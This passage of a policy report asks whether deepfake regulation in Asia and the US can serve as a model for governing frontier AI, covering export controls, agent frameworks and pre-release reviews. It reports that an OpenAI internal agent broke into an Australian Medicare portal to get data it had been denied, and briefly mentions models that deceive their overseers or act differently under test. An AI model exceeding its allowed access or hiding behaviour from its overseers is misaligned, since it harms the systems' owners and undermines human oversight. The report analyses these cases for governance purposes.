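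The amendments also raised the law's maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for security failures with especially serious consequences, such as disabling critical infrastructure. A frontier developer might face such a fine if poor security on its own network caused that kind of damage, but its liability would not depend on how capable its model was.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls based on the technology itself. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

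The draft controls apply if a Chinese company installs a model on the restricted list on servers in Malaysia to serve customers there, but not if Malaysians use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A customer who wanted help with a cyberattack could get the same answers either way. The draft therefore restricts who can obtain Chinese technology more than what people can do with it, which suggests that competition with the United States matters at least as much as misuse.

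The draft mostly exempts open-weight models. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and other open-source exports get simplified licensing. The exemption is sensible for existing models, because nobody can take them back. The effect on new models depends largely on how simple the licensing is. Automatic approval would change little, but if officials checked each model for dangerous abilities before release, China would have one of the first binding safety reviews of open-weight models.

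Part of the plan already applies. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). There appear to be no reported penalties yet.

China already restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations in August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. The new draft extends export restrictions to AI much more widely. China's frontier policy therefore reuses two older sets of tools, content regulation for services offered to the public and trade law for technology that leaves the country. Its guidance on weapons and loss of control remains advisory.

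### Singapore's voluntary frameworks

Singapore has regulated deepfakes with binding orders, but has mostly given AI developers advice. Its 2024 framework for generative AI covers nine areas, including testing, security, incident reporting and content provenance, which addresses deepfakes through labels and watermarks that show where a file came from.

In January 2026, IMDA published a framework for AI agents, which can plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software. It asks organisations to:

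- assess the risks in advance, and limit what an agent can do and which data and tools it can reach
- make particular people responsible for it, and have them approve important actions
- test it before use and monitor it afterwards
- give the people who use it the information and training they need

A travel company could apply the framework to an agent that books flights. It might limit how much the agent can spend, require an employee to approve any non-refundable booking, and deny the agent access to customers' medical details. The framework warns that people who approve many requests may stop checking them properly. An employee who approves 300 bookings a day may hardly review them at all.

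The advice is practical, but it mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It does less about the underlying frontier model, which the travel company did not train and can't inspect. If the model had learned to hide mistakes from its supervisors, careful spending limits would reduce the damage but not reveal the problem.

Singapore leaves research on such problems to scientists. In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The institute studies how to test AI systems and runs joint tests with its counterparts in other countries. In 2025, for example, it led tests of AI agents that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It can't make a company hand over a model.

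The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from the United States and China. They agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after deployment. The Singapore Consensus argues that rival companies and countries can share some safety research because they all benefit from it, much as competing airlines benefit from knowing why a plane crashed. Hosting the meeting gives Singapore some influence that its small AI industry would not, but the participants did not commit their governments or employers to anything.

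None of these measures uses the directions that Singapore developed for online content. The measures are voluntary, so there is nothing to enforce, and it is unclear how many companies follow them. IMDA could find out by asking large deployers to publish which parts of the framework for agents they have adopted, without making any of them compulsory.

Singapore does not appear to have proposed a binding law on frontier models in 2026. The government has explained that it does not require content filters because testing standards are still developing, and that reason applies even more to frontier risks. A small country might also worry that developers would withhold their best models if it imposed duties that larger markets did not. Australia is also a small market for frontier developers, but in November 2026 its government announced plans for a law that would require independent evaluations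 and incident reports from frontier companies that do business there, and for a dedicated regulator. It has not yet decided exactly which companies the law will cover or when it will start.

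## Do the lessons carry over to frontier AI?

Few people seem to have argued outright that deepfake law should serve as a model or a warning for governing frontier AI. But scholars of Chinese regulation, campaigners against deepfakes and critics of US policy have each made parts of the case for one or the other.

### The argument for a template

The argument has three premises:

1. China, Singapore and South Korea have made companies register AI services, assess them before launch, or remove harmful content.
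2. A government can attach the same duties to other harms.
3. Regulators who enforce these duties gain skill, and they can amend the rules quickly.

If all three are true, governments can build their rules for frontier AI on deepfake law instead of starting afresh.

The published work closest to this view is *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). They concede that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security failures. But companies must already test a service before launch, monitor it afterwards and respond quickly to problems, and Zhang and colleagues think regulators could extend those duties to catastrophes. The idea of a register also has support outside China, where Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called for a national registry of large AI models.

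The usual objection to the duties these three governments imposed is weaker for frontier AI. The objection is that the duties affect only companies with something to lose, such as X, which could lose its Indonesian users, or a Chinese start-up, which could lose its place in an app store. They hardly affect someone running an open-weight model at home. But few companies can afford to build frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States, all of which have staff, investors and customers that a government can reach.

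Campaigners made a similar argument about deepfakes in early 2024. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) pointed out that the chain starts with a few companies and ends with billions of possible users, and the group wanted duties at every link. Three weeks later an open letter with the same title, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), asked governments to:

- make deepfake child pornography a crime even when the children are fictional
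- punish anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps to spread them
- require developers and distributors to stop their products from making harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if their safeguards are "too easily circumvented"

More than 850 people signed the open letter calling for deepfakes to be outlawed within days of its release, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024), and the total later reached 1,655. The signatories include the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, according to PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter*. In *Combatting deepfakes*, Miotti and Wasil (2024) also propose holding companies that supply computing power accountable.

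Although the letter asked only for deepfake laws, its reasoning fits frontier AI better. Hobbyists cannot train a frontier model, but they have published tens of thousands of model variants that depict real people, and any of them can start a new deepfake supply chain. As a result, there are many more people near the top of the deepfake chain than ControlAI assumed.

The idea that duties can move from one harm to another has some precedent. The letter borrowed from the law on malware and child abuse material, under which several parties in the supply chain can be responsible. China could likewise extend its chatbot tests to cover pathogens.

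Zhang and colleagues want to go further by requiring "frontier safety policies". A developer with such a policy names the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets a threshold for each, and commits to what it will do if a model crosses one. It repeats the tests at set intervals. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this kind in July 2025. Under this framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" gets stronger safeguards and closer oversight. Crossing a "red line" can stop its release or further development. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents.

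A company has to perform the same duty more reliably when the potential harm is more serious. A filter that misses one harmful request in 1,000 may be good enough for an image generator. But if a filter on questions about pathogens also misses one in 1,000, at random, someone who rephrases a question 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.999^1000).

China already requires providers to verify their users' identities, which would help here. If a company closes an account after 50 suspicious attempts, the user's chance of success falls to about 5%, and the identity check makes it hard to open another account. Compliance Week expects China to handle a dangerous model in roughly this way, with a filing that requires real-name registration and logging.

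Chinese institutions can also test models for dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden opinions. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which a government-affiliated institute evaluated 15 code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. If the CAC added a test like this to its pre-launch review, a rule about content would also partly regulate capabilities.

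China's record partly supports the claim that regulators amend rules quickly. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), China is the only regime to have legislated for each generation of the technology as it arrived. The CAC and its partners issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and labels, which all took effect within a period of three and a half years. But China has not yet issued an instrument for AI agents, although its safety framework lists them as a risk.

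That speed also depends on who writes the rules. Chinese agencies issued these four sets themselves, while a comprehensive AI law, which the State Council put on its legislative agenda in 2023, has still not passed. A democracy can get some of the same speed by letting an agency write detailed codes under a general statute, as Singapore did with its scam codes in August 2026. Legislators then need to be more careful about what the statute lets the agency do.

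The claim about skill is less convincing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the bodies with authority over frontier AI in China and the United States lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. Officials who have reviewed hundreds of chatbots do know how to get test accounts, set deadlines and make developers try again, which a new regulator would need years to learn. But both a new regulator and the CAC would still have to hire biologists and security engineers.

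### The argument for a warning

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. The tools act on content that people can see, usually after it has done harm.
2. Severe harms from frontier AI may happen before a model's release, or be irreversible.
3. Enforcement weakens at borders and once a model's weights are public.
4. Broad powers over content invite political use.

If these are true, a government that copied deepfake law would reassure the public without making it much safer.

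China's filing system is an exception to the claim that the tools act late, because officials question a chatbot before its launch. But the review judges a model mainly by its answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most worrying risks, such as a model that deceives the people it works for, are likely to arise during training. Users generally can't detect such a problem, so a rule about how they use the model won't solve it. A reviewer with a list of test questions may miss it too, particularly if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

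Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that involve no public release. A developer might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, or guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might also own a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, which are much safer apart than together. A content regulator would not learn of any of these risks from a published image or post.

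Many harms from frontier models will be less severe, and late action will still do some good. A fraud victim can sometimes recover the money, and an engineer can patch a hacked website. The premise holds mainly for the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic, but those cases are the main reason to have special rules for frontier models.

Enforcement is hardest when a model's weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, a government has only one company to deal with. Takedown orders and criminal penalties for users apply only afterwards. China could act before publication, but according to Compliance Week, what to do about open-weight releases would be its hardest decision, because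 free models are its most successful way of reaching users abroad.

This premise is therefore a good reason not to rely on removal orders for frontier AI. It also strengthens the case for a duty that applies before release, so supporters of a template can cite it too.

The record on content strongly supports the political premise. China's reviewers test what chatbots say about Taiwan, and Singapore's ministers have used POFMA against their critics. Someone who favours the template could reply that rules for frontier AI don't need such powers. A law can require tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen without listing forbidden opinions or including a clause about the nation's image.

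The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, sees the danger in the veto itself. It describes how China's light registration system turned into licensing and warns that the White House could do something similar. If a company needs the government's approval before it can earn revenue, officials can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety, even if the official test covers only pathogens.

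The conclusion about false assurance assumes that people would be less careful about a system that had passed a review. For example, a hospital might buy a chatbot because it had passed a government review, without knowing that reviewers had mostly asked it about politics. There seems to be no good evidence on whether buyers make this mistake. A regulator could reduce the risk by publishing what it tested and what it didn't.

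### Four cases

Both arguments are easier to judge on particular cases, and the four here include three hypothetical ones and one real one. In the first, a student uses a nudifying app to make a fake nude of a classmate and posts it in a group chat. In the second, a realistic fake of a candidate appears two days before an election. In the third, a public chatbot gives an untrained user effective help with a dangerous pathogen. The fourth is the real case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026.

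The table treats each tool as if it were available wherever the case happened.

| Tool | Deepfake of a classmate | Fake candidate video | Biological help | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's penalties for sexual deepfakes | Yes, though many offenders are minors | Only if sexual | No | No |
| Election bans | No | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore's removal orders | Yes | Yes | At best after the user has the answer | No, there was nothing to remove |
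| China's filing and review | Yes, if the app's developer files it | Yes, if the developer files the tool | Only if reviewers test for it | No, the agent was internal |
| China's labels | May help to trace the maker | Warn viewers, if they survive | No | No |
| Developer liability | Yes, if the authorities can reach the developer | Possibly | Possibly, after the harm | Possibly |
| South Korea's Article 32 | No, the model is too small | Unlikely | Yes, if it covers the model | Partly, if it covers the model |

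Five of the seven tools could help with the classmate's picture, and one can work where another fails. If the app doesn't block the request, the victim can ask for the picture's removal, and police can look for the student who made it. The candidate video is similar, except that the response has to come within two days, because prosecuting the maker a year later won't change the votes.

The pathogen case is different because only China's review and South Korea's Article 32 could do much before the user has the answer. The review currently concentrates on other subjects, and the ministry hasn't publicly applied Article 32 to any model. Liability might encourage developers to be careful, but if an outbreak could cause far more damage than a developer could pay for, the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak for the size of the risk.

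A removal order would also do little good, even if officials issued it within a minute, because the user needs to read the instructions only once. If officials publicised the order, other people might learn which chatbot to try.

The table therefore supports the warning for tools that start from a picture or a post. It gives more support to the template where a duty starts from the company's product, since officials could change what they test for without changing the rest of the system. The Medicare breach is harder to address with either kind of tool, because OpenAI had neither published any content nor launched the agent.

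### The Medicare breach

Someone at OpenAI, or an automated process there, had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards usually found in public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data.

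Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
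| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the main cybersecurity and AI safety bodies have been told | 92 |

OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model had also read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or deleted anything. OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for a day and a half.

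Most regulation of deepfakes depends on victims' complaints. Singapore's OSC, for example, acts on victims' reports, and the election bans rely heavily on candidates to report fakes. But Services Australia couldn't complain for 12 weeks because it didn't know about the breach. Content regulators can search public websites for unreported fakes, but they can't search a company's internal records.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. If those 72 hours had started on 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, and did so only through a later review of billions of test and training runs. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor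 internal agents.

The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of the review it commissioned. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government could therefore still decide against mandatory reporting. However, the planned regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify it "rapidly", refuse independent checks of their models or breach security duties (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

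The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This resembles the third demand of the open letter. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, which would be hard in OpenAI's case because nobody there seems to have wanted the agent to hack anything. They would still have to show what steps were reasonable. With hindsight, running an agent with internet access and weaker safeguards than a public model looks like a poor choice. Researchers sometimes need to test models without safeguards, but they could do so on a network with no route to real websites.

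Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor. It exposed delays in finding and reporting the agent while doing little harm. The same agent in a hospital's network might have done serious damage, and finding and reporting it could have taken just as long.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. China and South Korea also have difficulty finding such people. Australia plans to use its existing AI Safety Institute for the tests, so it will at least not have to build a new organisation for them.

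### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop frontier AI, regardless of which models they run. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

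In their view, models change too fast to be a good trigger for regulation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, could outperform many larger ones at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual compute thresholds. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would bring the model under the law. The list of companies that spend a billion dollars on research changes more slowly, and officials don't need to understand neural networks to keep track of it.

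They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a factory-made drug as a product because it generally doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A frontier model is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on who can modify it, what other software it works with and whether anyone is monitoring it.

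A rule of this kind could have covered the Medicare agent from the start. OpenAI almost certainly spends enough to qualify, and it wouldn't have mattered how much compute the agent's model had used or whether the company planned to release it. The regulator could have required OpenAI to log what its internal agents did and to check the logs every week.

Spending is still an imperfect measure of danger. A company might spend $300 million, train its model partly on a larger model's answers and end up with a model nearly as capable as the larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the rule would exempt small companies, because they want to spare start-ups and focus the regulator's limited staff on the largest developers. That exemption is reasonable while the most dangerous abilities appear first at the biggest companies. If capable models became cheap to build, it would become a serious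 gap, and a government would need another trigger besides spending.

A regulator also can't easily check a foreign company's research budget. South Korea's AI Basic Act deals with a similar difficulty by using revenue and daily users to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. A country that hosts no frontier developers could use the same measures to decide which companies have safety duties.

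The proposal gives little detail on what companies would have to do. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, sets out one option, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules all frontier developers would have to follow. The organisation could enforce its rules directly, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. It could also hire specialists more easily than a ministry can. Companies might write lenient rules for themselves, so the article calls for careful design of the organisation's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency.

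Company-level rules would do almost nothing for the classmate in the first case, because the developers of nudifying apps spend far less than a billion dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that identity fraud and child sexual abuse material are already illegal, and they leave room for other laws on how people use AI. A government would need both company-level rules and deepfake laws, with different staff enforcing each.

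### Pre-release access in the United States

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models before release, under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes access for up to 30 days before a model goes to selected partners, while Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes access for up to 30 days before public release. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

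Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two advanced models from Anthropic, and the company had to withdraw them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch 12 days later. The agencies finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

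Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, argues that no single step created a licence, but that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. In October, he noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered.

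Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* compares the US plan with China's reviews. Both involve a government test before launch, but China's system is tied to information control, while the US plan's stated aims are national security, cybersecurity and safety.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated basis | Rules on generative AI services | Executive order, with export controls in the background |
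| Which models | Public services that could influence opinion | Models with advanced cyber abilities, as the head of the National Security Agency decides |
| Main test | Forbidden answers | A classified benchmark of cyber abilities |
| Time | Typically two to five months | Up to 30 days of access |
| Published rules | Yes, though many details are informal | The framework is unpublished |

In principle, the US scheme suits frontier AI better because it selects models by testing what they can do, which avoids the problems of a compute threshold. But the benchmark is classified, so developers can't study it in advance, and a model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

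Critics disagree about what is wrong with the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it built useful "scaffolding" but should have made it mandatory. Sheehan uses the same word for China's registry. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Congress could address both criticisms by passing a law with clear criteria, which would make the duty compulsory and limit the discretion. Making the current arrangement compulsory without such a law would address Olaizola Rosenblat's criticism but worsen the problem Heath describes.

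Conner describes how a president could abuse the system. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats the same status, or they could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. These examples are hypothetical, and he accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, also describes the government as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

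The US case therefore changes the political assumption behind the warning, because the order regulates cyber abilities and still gave officials a power they could use against a company they disliked. The most important question seems to be whether officials can delay a launch without publishing their criteria or defending the decision in court. China's content tests are far more intrusive, but a Chinese developer can at least read the national standard on what its chatbot should refuse.

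Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A deadline would also help. If officials had to give a court their reasons within, say, 14 days or let the launch go ahead, they could still stop a dangerous model but would find it harder to use an unexplained delay as a bargaining tool. Some evidence might have to stay secret, since publicly describing a model's best hacking technique could spread what the restriction is meant to contain, but a judge could examine that evidence in private.

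Even a well-designed review before release would miss some of the risk. It would probably not have caught the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because that agent was already running inside OpenAI.
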